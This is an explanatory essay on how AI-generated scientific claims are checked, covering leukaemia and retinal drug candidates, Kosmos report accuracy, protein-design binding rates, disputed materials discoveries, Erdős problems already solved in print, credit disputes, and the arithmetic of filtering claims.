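Scientists working with Google tested the five drugs on leukaemia cells, using a line of non-cancerous blood cells called TK6 as a control. They ran each experiment three times. Three of the drugs reduced the leukaemia cells' viability. The most potent was binimetinib, an approved melanoma drug, which reached half its maximum effect at concentrations as low as 2 nanomolar. It took a much higher dose to affect TK6 cells similarly.

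In a second round, Co-Scientist had to find candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence in leukaemia and no help from experts. Specialists chose three from its list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a leukaemia cells were 18 times as sensitive to it as the control cells. The other three leukaemia lines are less encouraging:

| Cells | KIRA6 concentration for half the maximum effect |
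|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nanomolar |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nanomolar |
| TK6 (control) | 180 nanomolar |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nanomolar |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nanomolar |

A useful cancer drug has to harm cancer cells at doses that spare healthy ones. KIRA6 did so clearly in one of four leukaemia lines. In two others, the dose needed to affect the cancer cells was higher than the dose that affected the controls, by about five times in one line and ten times in the other.

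Another project looked for treatments for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Experts selected three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypotheses, and researchers tested drugs based on them in organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that behave somewhat like the organ. Drugs based on two of the three hypotheses reduced fibrosis without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already approved to treat a cancer.

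Co-Scientist also proposed that certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria by using the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. A research group had already reached this conclusion by experiment but had not yet published it. The match is good evidence that the system can find a correct explanation, which it did in only two days. But the researchers chose the question knowing that it had an answer, which scientists cannot do when they are looking for something new.

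FutureHouse tested Robin's first five drugs in its own laboratory. The researchers exposed retinal cells to a drug for an hour, added beads that glow once a cell has swallowed them, and measured the glow three hours later. Control cells received only the solvent, DMSO. Y-27632 increased phagocytosis, the process by which cells swallow particles. The drug blocks an enzyme called ROCK, which helps control the cell's internal skeleton.

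Robin then proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Finch calculated that it had increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same data gave 1.75-fold. Both results show an effect, but Finch's is about four times as large. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but there was very little of it, so this step does not obviously explain the gap.

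Ghareeb and colleagues say that ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, but they used ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. They acknowledge that a proper comparison would need more doses. The success of ROCK inhibitors was also fairly predictable, because the 2021 paper *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* had already found that three of them promoted phagocytosis in retinal cells. Robin's contribution was to propose using this effect against dry macular degeneration.

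The journal version, *A multi-agent system for automating scientific discovery* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2026), reports that a second drug, KL001, also worked in cells. According to FutureHouse (2025), nobody has given KL001 to a human.

| Project | Candidates put forward | Tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs chosen with oncologists | 30 | 5 | 3 reduced viability |
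| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | A ranked list | 3 | 1 reduced viability in several cell lines |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia drug combinations | – | 7 | Mostly stronger together in one cell line, mixed in another |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets chosen from a ranked list | 3 | 2 reduced fibrosis in organoids |
| Robin, first round | 30 | 5 | Y-27632 increased phagocytosis |
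| Robin, second round | A further list | 10 | Ripasudil had the largest effect |

Like Aletheia's proofs, these results do not give a base rate, because people tested only candidates that AI judges and human experts had already picked. The Co-Scientist experiments also had no comparison group of drugs that oncologists picked without AI, so they cannot show how much the system added.

People spent far less time getting the hypotheses than testing them. An expert spent less than an hour writing Co-Scientist's instructions for the leukaemia project and about three hours reviewing its proposals. Robin's assay takes about four hours, but the cells must first grow to cover the dish and then mature for another seven days.

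### Checking a Kosmos report

Kosmos analyses existing data, so scientists can check much of its output without a laboratory. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of the system's reports and asked experts to reproduce them or find support for them in the literature. The experts did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

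| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Claim from the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The last type matters most to a reader, because a discovery is usually an interpretation of several results. Its rate is also the least certain, since with only 19 statements the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable, and the experts found that it often overstated its claims.

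Each discovery that Kosmos writes up contains about 25 claims, so at the overall error rate about five would be wrong. Every claim links to its code or source, but someone still has to read that material and judge whether the claim is right. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automated method can do this reliably.

The paper presents seven discoveries, of which three repeat findings scientists had already made and four add something new. It reports no new laboratory experiments on any of them, although experiments on one were under way in November 2025.

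That one concerns SOD2, a protein that may protect the heart against scarring. Kosmos used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited genetic differences as a natural experiment. If people born with variants that raise SOD2 also tend to have less scarring, the protein may be part of the reason, since scarring cannot change inherited genes. Human researchers separately analyzed the same data and also ranked SOD2 first, and 31 of the 32 proteins that each analysis found significant were the same.

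Kosmos then suggested a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule binds, but the standard databases list no predicted binding site at that position. The statistical result held up but the proposed mechanism is in doubt, which fits the accuracy figures in the table.

In another of the discoveries, Kosmos found that as mice age, neurons in a brain region vulnerable to Alzheimer's disease make less of a group of proteins called flippases. It proposed that this exposes a molecule on the cell surface that prompts immune cells to eat the neuron. The researchers found the same pattern, with smaller changes, in another group's mouse data, and a comparable trend in human brains. This supports the pattern, but to test the explanation, someone would have to change flippase levels and see whether more neurons survive.

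### The ladder from simulation to patient

A hypothesis about a treatment has to pass a series of checks, each slower and more expensive than the one before. The times below are rough estimates.

| Check | What a pass shows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation or existing data | The idea fits what a model or dataset contains | Minutes to days |
| Cell or organoid assay | The treatment has the intended effect on isolated cells | Days to months |
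| Animal study | It has an effect in a whole body, at a dose the animal survives | Months to a few years |
| Clinical trials | It is safe enough and helps patients | Often about ten years in all |

Independent replication, in which a different team repeats the work, can take place at any of these stages. It takes about as long as the original experiment, and often longer because published methods leave out details.

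*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen and colleagues, 2024) covers 367 treatments tested in animals. Half reached a study in humans, 40% reached a randomised trial and 5% won approval, which typically took five, seven and ten years respectively.

The clinical stages alone eliminate more than nine in ten drug programmes. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, covers the decade to 2020. Of the programmes that entered each stage, 52% passed phase I, 29% passed phase II, 58% passed phase III and 91% of those submitted for approval won it. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 7.9%.

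Phase I mostly tests whether people can tolerate a drug. Phase II is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works in patients, and it has the lowest pass rate. Success in phase I is therefore weak evidence that a drug will pass phase II. Success in isolated cells is also weak evidence that a drug will work in patients. Isolated cells have no liver to break the drug down and no immune system to react to it, and the dose that works in a dish may be impossible to reach in a patient.

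Binimetinib was the strongest of Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates in cells, but an earlier phase II trial had found limited benefit when patients took it on its own. Those patients had a particular group of mutations, and earlier treatments had failed. Gottweis and colleagues reply that Co-Scientist proposed the drug as a first treatment for newly diagnosed patients, whose disease may respond differently. That is possible, but they cite no trial that has tested it.

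Their paper also weakens this reply. When they asked Co-Scientist where binimetinib might fit in clinical practice, it suggested frail patients who have already had many treatments, because the drug avoids dangerous interactions with common antifungal medicines. This makes binimetinib safer for such patients, but they are similar to the group in which the trial found little benefit.

The early checks still have some value. Ineichen and colleagues found that positive results in animals agreed with results in humans 86% of the time. Since only 5% of the treatments won approval, many must have looked promising in early human studies and failed later. One likely reason is that small early studies, in animals or people, often exaggerate effects.

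*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington et al., 2021) describes an attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. The team completed 50, partly because the papers lacked necessary details and some of the original researchers did not help. Where the original experiment had found an effect, the effect in the repeat was typically 85% smaller. Human scientists designed all these experiments, so the results reflect the normal reliability of the literature that Robin and Co-Scientist draw on. Gottweis and colleagues list the risk of passing on irreproducible findings among Co-Scientist's limitations.

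Choosing drugs that doctors already use removes some of the risk. Ripasudil's safety record in the eye could shorten early testing, but it provides little evidence about whether the drug would slow macular degeneration. Nature Asia notes that such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, FutureHouse called the discovery promising but in need of further validation.

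### Protein design, where the first test is quick

Testing whether a designed protein binds to its target is much faster than testing whether a drug cures a disease. A laboratory can make hundreds of small proteins and test each one, so a design method can be useful even if most of its designs fail.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, gives results from such a test. GPT-6.2, a general-purpose model, reasoned and wrote code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five human proteins. *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 of the designed proteins, and 35 (10.9%) showed evidence of binding.

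The 10.9% binding rate came from a combination of tools. Specialised biology models turned GPT-6.2's shapes into amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test. Without this selection, a smaller share of the tested designs might have bound.

The average also hides large differences between targets. A Japanese report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), gives the number of successes for each:

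| Target | Designs that bound |
|---|---|
| IL-17A | 18 |
| VEGF-A | 8 |
| PD-L1 | 5 |
| IL-7Rα | 3 |
| TrkA | 1 |

If Onava tested about 64 designs for each target, the success rate ranged from 28% for IL-17A to under 2% for TrkA. At those rates, a laboratory that tested 30 designs per target would almost certainly find a binder for IL-17A but would have less than a 40% chance of finding one for TrkA.

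The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported a success rate of 19%, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (凤凰网, 2026). This is only roughly comparable with GPT-6.2's results, because the two experiments used different sets of targets and GPT-6.2's results depended heavily on the target.

A second experiment had much higher success rates because it started from proteins that already worked. The model redesigned the loops that bind six small antibodies to their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still bound. It also redesigned pieces of antibody drugs, and 179 of those 272 versions (66%) still bound.

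OpenAI also reported results from a computer benchmark for building proteins around a fixed structural feature. Its newest internal model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2, whose designs Onava tested, scored slightly below RFdiffusion. These scores are predictions about shape, and nobody had made the internal model's designs in a laboratory when OpenAI published the results.

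Binding to a target is only an early requirement for a drug. A protein that binds its target may also bind other molecules, break down in the blood, have no useful effect or be unsafe. Each of these problems needs its own test, and the later tests take as long for an AI-designed protein as for any other.

The first measurement settles some laboratory questions. In a project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 directed an automated laboratory to find ways of making proteins outside living cells with a high yield at a low cost. The laboratory could measure the yield directly. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* reports that only two of the 480 plates of experiments GPT-5 designed had fundamental flaws. One of the model's findings was that an inexpensive ingredient had a disproportionately large effect on yield.

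### The dispute over new materials

In materials science, by contrast, it can be hard to tell whether a laboratory has made the predicted substance at all. On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 381,000 of which should be stable. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes the system. A crystal counts as stable in such calculations if it has less energy than any mixture of other known or predicted substances made of the same atoms. If some mixture has less energy, the crystal would tend to break down into it.

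Other scientists had independently made 736 of the predicted structures by then. These matches are evidence that the method can predict stable crystals, but they cover about 0.2% of the crystals listed as stable and are skewed toward the kinds that chemists already knew how to make.

On the same day, Szymanski and colleagues published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), about the A-Lab in Berkeley, California. Its robots mixed powders, heated them in furnaces and identified the products from how they scattered X-rays. The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database, and the researchers cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. They reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds, all supposedly new, in 17 days.

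Chemists soon questioned the identifications. Leeman and colleagues examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Some of the software's fits to the data were poor, but the most common problem was subtler and affected about two thirds of the claimed successes.

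Suppose a crystal contains equal numbers of atoms of two similar metals. The usual calculation assumes an ordered crystal, with each metal in its own fixed positions, but in a real sample the two metals may be scattered at random over the same positions. Chemists may have known the disordered version for decades, while the ordered version looks new because it appears in no database. The two versions can produce almost identical X-ray patterns.

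Heat favours the disordered version of a crystal because randomly mixing two metals in equal amounts lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 for each shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,200 kelvin, a typical furnace temperature, this is about 0.072 electronvolts. Whether a predicted crystal counts as stable often depends on smaller differences than that. GNoME's calculations describe crystals at absolute zero, where this term is zero.

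Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but said the project aimed to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots did carry out the syntheses without human help, which Leeman and colleagues did not dispute. But the original claim was also that the materials were new, and the X-ray data did not support that. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, still cite the A-Lab as a case where success depended on reliably identifying the product.

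Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, looked through GNoME's list of stable structures and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many of the structures were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce to be practical.

A later project had the same problem with disorder. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that MatterGen, which generates crystals with requested properties, had designed a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. A laboratory made it and measured a stiffness within 20% of the target. The researchers acknowledged that the sample's metals were disordered. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the disordered compound had been known since 1972 and was in MatterGen's training data. The stiffness prediction was still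 a useful result.

### Ideas that lose ground when someone tries them

All these projects tested candidates that looked good to a judge, and few also tested candidates that did not. A group at Stanford University ran controlled experiments to test how well such judgements predict results, using research on language models, where experiments are run on a computer instead of in a laboratory.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared research proposals by 49 specialists, who wrote one each, with an AI system's proposals on the same topics. A language model put all the proposals in the same style to make it harder to tell who had written them, and 79 specialists scored them blind. On a scale of one to ten, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. Reviewers thought the AI ideas might be slightly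 less feasible, but the study was too small to be sure.

Of the 4,000 short ideas the system wrote on each topic, only about 200 were distinct. As it generated more, fewer and fewer of the ideas were new.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang had 43 researchers carry out some of the ideas, randomly assigning each researcher an idea from an AI or a human. Each spent more than 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper, making only small changes to the original plan. Other specialists then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

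Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ones on every measure, including novelty, excitement and effectiveness. The AI ideas no longer scored higher overall, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher. The study covered only 43 projects, too few to show that the human ideas were better, but it is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas from the proposals alone. The finished papers let reviewers consider results, comparisons with existing methods and practical problems, which the proposals didn't contain.

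Random assignment is the study's main strength, because it rules out the possibility that better researchers picked the human ideas. The results may not carry over to current systems or to other sciences, because the AI ideas came from a 2024 model and the projects were all in one field. The study would also be hard to repeat, since carrying out the 43 ideas took more than 4,000 hours of skilled work.

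Si and colleagues removed most of that labour in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026). They built a system in which AI agents write the code for each idea, run it and return a score. One task was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and another was to improve a model's accuracy in mathematics through further training. After ten rounds of proposing ideas, testing them and building on the best, the system cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7 and raised the accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%.

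A computer can quickly score results on both tasks, so the system could test its ideas instead of relying on a judge's opinion. Using the scores to train the model that proposed the ideas worked less well. The model's average idea improved, but its best ideas did not, because it learned to keep proposing simple changes that were likely to run.

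## Novelty, importance and understanding

A mathematical result can be correct and still be already known, unimportant or impossible to explain. Proof checkers don't test for these faults, so mathematicians have to look for them in other ways.

### Solutions that were already in print

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, the company's vice president for science, then announced in a post he later deleted that the model had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom lists a problem as open when he knows of no solution, so a listed problem may already have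 been solved.

The search was still useful. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) reports that the solution to Problem 1043 was in a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper by Pommerenke. Even the review of the paper in the database MathSciNet had overlooked it. The comment relied on an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that the researchers could check the proof. Bloom called the model's work "surprising and useful" in The New York Times' *AI technology has solved something not even the smartest humans can*.

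Others soon made the same mistake. At Christmas 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted what he believed was the first solution to an open Erdős problem that an AI had found on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. Another problem that AI solved around that time had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

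A model can also reproduce a published proof without naming its source. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had wondered for years about a question in coding theory. It concerns n points and all the lines joining pairs of them. A parity check is a chosen set of these lines, and a group of points fails the check if it contains an odd number of the chosen lines. They wanted to know how many checks are needed for every group of two or more points to fail at least one.

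For three points, one check that uses all three lines is enough, because each pair of points contains one of the lines and the whole group contains three. After several wrong arguments, GPT-5 proved that n points need at least n/2 checks, rounded down, and the researchers found a construction that needs no more than that. They then learned that Noga Alon had posted the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was identical to his. When they asked GPT-5 Pro about the question in a new conversation, it found Alon's paper.

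### Ideas used without credit

Two of the ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 drew complaints about credit. One was a new limit on how densely equal balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. OpenAI's paper presented the use of the Mellin transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, as its first new idea, but Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published that idea in 2016. In *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?*, Miller (2026) wrote that the 2016 paper was the first result of a Google search for the obvious terms.

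Miller was "deeply impressed" by the result. He believes OpenAI trained the model on his paper. This is plausible, but outsiders cannot confirm it. His paper needed to be cited either way, because mathematicians are expected to credit earlier work even if they rediscover it independently.

The other complaint concerned non-sofic groups, which simpler groups cannot approximate in a certain way. OpenAI's model built on a 2016 result of Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom to prove that such groups exist. Kun had shown how to split certain finite graphs into well-connected pieces, and he and Thom later showed what follows when there is only one piece. According to the Rényi Institute, where Kun works, the model's new contribution was a way to match the pieces and extract one to which the 2019 theorem applies.

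This complaint was mainly about publicity. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, said that OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the paper. But the announcement said there had been no progress on the main result for the ten problems in at least a decade. OpenAI later changed the wording, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*.

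Checking that a proof is correct does not show whether the result is new or whether earlier work has been credited. Lean's kernel only checks a proof against a formal statement, so it would also accept a proof copied from a 1961 paper. A new result must be absent from the whole literature, so a single earlier paper can refute a claim of novelty, but no search can fully confirm one. Mathematicians now report on Bloom's site when an AI search finds no published solution, which Bubeck and colleagues call a "soft certificate" that none exists.

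Formal checking does help with the opposite fault, citing something that does not exist. *QED* (2026) reports that a high percentage of the citations in research-level proofs by strong models had errors, including invented theorems. An invented theorem cannot support a complete Lean proof, because Lean's kernel also requires a proof of that theorem.

### What makes a result matter

The importance of a result depends largely on what other mathematicians can do with it. OpenAI lists five papers that followed its unit-distance counterexample. In one of them, Bloom and three colleagues disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that a set of numbers must produce many different sums or many different products. Nobody could have learned this by checking the original proof, though an expert might have guessed that its methods would be useful elsewhere.

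Mathematicians have often treated the difficulty of a theorem as a sign of its importance. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) argues that the profession gives its best jobs to people who prove hard theorems and little credit to those who find good definitions or explain things well. Bessis became known for proving a classical conjecture about reflection groups. The proof depended on a definition from an earlier paper that he never submitted to a journal, and he considers the definition the better piece of mathematics.

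Rewarding people for proving theorems worked reasonably well when proving a hard one usually meant developing new ideas and training people to use them. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) warns that proofs may stop bringing these benefits when AI companies make solved problems their goal. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

### Tao's five stages

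Tao's essay, based on his lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, begins with the goal of solving as many problems as possible. He finds this goal inadequate and adds to it until it has five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | What AI contributes, according to Tao |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Someone finds an argument | A large increase in speed in many cases |
| Verification | A person or proof assistant confirms it | A large increase in speed in many cases |
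| Exposition | Someone explains it clearly | Fluent but often unhelpful writing, likely to improve |
| Publication | Referees accept it and other mathematicians digest it | Filters for weak papers, but no replacement for referees |
| Absorption into standard theory | Mathematicians find the best proof and put it in textbooks | The least help of all |

Tao expects unfinished work to pile up before each later stage because AI speeds up the early stages most. Proofs would wait for verification, verified proofs for a readable explanation, and readable papers for referees, a backlog he calls "proof indigestion". His forecast for the last two stages rests on his view that acceptance by a community is slow and human by nature, and he has no measurements to support it.

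Tao also thinks that a proof can be too polished. Human authors leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. AI-written proofs are often long on trivial steps and too brief on the new ones, as the referees in First Proof also found. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared AI and human proofs of propositions from Euclid's *Elements* by looking at which earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs were nearly twice as similar to one another as to the human ones. This is good evidence of a distinct style, but it doesn't show that the style is harder to follow.

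Tao suggests that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

By this standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still incomplete in late November 2026. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Levent Alpöge had released no paper explaining the argument. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted his figure of 250,000 pages for a written version was a joke, and that the real length is about 60,000 pages.

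### Unexplained results as a debt

In software, technical debt is the extra work that a quick solution leaves for later. Henry Cohn applies the idea to proofs in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). Cohn argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who don't understand a subject rarely know which question would help them most. An answer on its own may therefore be of little use even to the person who asked for it.

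Cohn's example of an unexplained result is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn assumes for the sake of argument that the proof is valid. Even so, it has had little influence, because most mathematicians cannot follow it. Cohn says that AI solutions are also often cryptic and needlessly complicated, though they may contain important new ideas. Somebody has to work through them, and the profession gives less credit for that than for the original discovery.

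A claimed solution can also discourage people from working on a problem. Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk and never wrote out the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would write it, but later realised that claiming the result had removed the incentive. Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he stopped trying once AI began to solve them.

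*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues for a narrower definition, in which an unexamined result becomes verification debt only when someone relies on it for a later claim or decision. By this definition, most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts create no debt until somebody uses them. If a result has a faithful formal statement and a machine-checked proof, using it in later work adds very little risk of error, though the gap in understanding remains.

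### Whether belief needs readers

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process. Mathematicians read the proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use the theorem in other work, and they grow more confident as the theorem survives. Formal proofs of program correctness were too long and mechanical for anyone to read, so the three concluded that such proofs could not earn the same trust.

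*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to OpenAI's October release. DeMillo and Lipton say that people still need to examine what a theorem is about, even when its definitions are formal. In the eighteenth century, Euler claimed that a solid with V vertices, E edges and F flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2. A cube does, since 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has twice as many of each, so V − E + F = 4. Mathematicians took about another hundred years to work out which solids the formula covers.

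The argument about definitions is sound, but their case against proof checkers is weaker. They say that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI model that wrote it, but the kernel checks the steps no matter what wrote them. Lean's 2026 bugs, which they cite, are a reason to run several checkers. They predict that checkers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but the certified proof of the Riemann hypothesis contradicts this.

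That proof is also a problem for the 1979 argument. Lean's users accepted the proof without reading it because people had already examined the formal statement and the checking programs. Their belief still depended on readers, but most of those readers had done their reading before the proof existed, and the same reading can support many later proofs.

DeMillo and Lipton also ask what use a proof is if nobody can read it. They compare a machine-verified proof to a single bit of information, verified or not verified. As a test, they suggest that an AI company submit one result to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone who can explain the result and answer questions.

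### Using an answer before anyone understands it

Knowing that a conjecture is true can be very useful, even without knowing why. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, a standard formula gives the number of primes up to x with an error of less than (√x ln x)/(8π), for any x of at least 2,657. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, that is less than one part in 10⁴⁶. If the hypothesis were known to be true, number theorists could use this bound unconditionally, along with many other results that depend on the hypothesis.

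According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematicians Scott Armstrong and Timothy Gowers think an explanation of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may come later. The essay also quotes Levent Doğan of Munich, who asks why AI should become extremely good at proving theorems but remain unable to explain them. It replies that AI may well learn to explain them, but mathematicians should wait for the explanation before accepting the result.

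Some evidence already supports Doğan's view. GPT-5 explained Pommerenke's German proofs, and Tao used AI to help write his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026) objects that relying on AI explanations reduces mathematicians to messengers. He compares them to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He thinks people fully understand an argument only by writing it themselves, and he opposes all use of AI in mathematics.

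People can still do that writing when the idea comes from AI. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and contributes to Bloom's site, says he studies, simplifies and generalizes the ideas he gets from models. He says the proofs he writes this way are simpler and easier to read than the originals.

András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that public knowledge should grow whether people or AI make the discoveries. He imagines cancer researchers who value the experience of running experiments and so turn down a cure that AI could find in weeks. He says that refusing to use AI on mathematical problems is just as hard to defend if those problems matter to the public, and that if they don't, it is unclear why the public should pay anyone to study them.

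One could answer that a problem can matter mainly because of the methods people invent while trying to solve it. Juhász replies that a readable AI proof lets everyone study its methods. This was true of the unit-distance proof, whose techniques other mathematicians used within days, but it isn't yet true of the Riemann proof.

Juhász and Cohn disagree less than their essays might suggest. Juhász argues against keeping AI away from certain problems, while Cohn complains about solutions that come without a good explanation. Cohn spent years on a sphere-packing problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he says her solution benefited everyone, including him.

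### Understanding as a way to catch errors

Critics of unexplained proofs often claim both that understanding is valuable in itself and that it catches errors other checks miss. The first claim is a judgement about what mathematics is for, so counting errors cannot settle it. The second is factual, and the evidence for it depends on the kind of error.

Readers are not especially good at finding faulty steps in a proof, and proof assistants are much more reliable. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be intelligible to people, but they also acknowledge that human proofs often have gaps and small mistakes.

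Understanding is useful for noticing that someone has proved the wrong thing. Gowers gives an example in the report by Bubeck and colleagues. He was studying a sequence of functions and wanted to show that it lay in a compact set, which would guarantee that a subsequence converged. He asked GPT-5 whether the functions that stay below a bell curve, and whose Fourier transforms do too, form a compact set. The model produced a proof in 22 seconds. One of his research students then pointed out that the only functions meeting this condition are multiples of the bell curve. Checking the proof would not have revealed that the theorem, though true, was useless for his purpose.

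Gowers then allowed wider bell curves, and GPT-5 wrongly told him that the new set was not compact. The condition requires a single curve that eventually lies above all the functions, but GPT-5's counterexample was a sequence of functions that each eventually fall below such a curve, with no single curve that works for all of them. Gowers believed the answer until he began to doubt it while writing about it. Writing exposed the error, as Weinreich would expect, but an attempt to prove the claim in Lean would also have exposed it.

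Similarly, a reader noticed the mismatch in Flyspeck's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which the kernel could not detect. But a careful team had missed it, and Guruswami and Gopalan understood GPT-5's proof well enough to build on it without realising that it was Alon's. These are individual cases that mathematicians chose to report, so they show that people who understand the mathematics can catch a badly chosen question or definition, but not how often they do.

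## The arithmetic of filtering claims

Experts cannot read everything that AI systems write, so an easier check usually filters the claims first. This may be an editor's quick look, a set of test cases or an AI reviewer. A few short formulas give the share of the remaining claims that are right, the hours experts need to check them, and the point at which a source is no longer worth reading.

### How many accepted claims are right

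Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 candidate claims, of which 2% are right. If a filter passes 95% of the right claims and 5% of the wrong ones, it passes 19 of the 20 right claims and 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 28% of the 68 claims that pass are right.

In general, let p be the base rate, t the share of right candidates that pass, and f the false-positive rate. Then:

Share of accepted claims that are right = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

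The filter misjudges only 5% of candidates, but wrong candidates outnumber right ones 49 to 1, so more wrong candidates than right ones pass. For comparison, experts found that 32% of the graded answers that had passed Aletheia's AI checker were technically correct.

Pauker points out in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research* (2005) that the calculation is simpler with odds. The odds that a candidate is right start at 1 to 49. Passing the filter multiplies them by t/f, which is 19, so they become 19 to 49, a probability of 28%.

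The formula assumes that someone knows all three rates. To measure f, people have to check some of the claims that the filter rejected.

The false-positive rate also depends on what produced the claims. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared programs by 17 AI models on a standard set of coding tests, using a more thorough set to determine which programs were correct. The share of wrong programs that passed the standard tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, a much stronger one.

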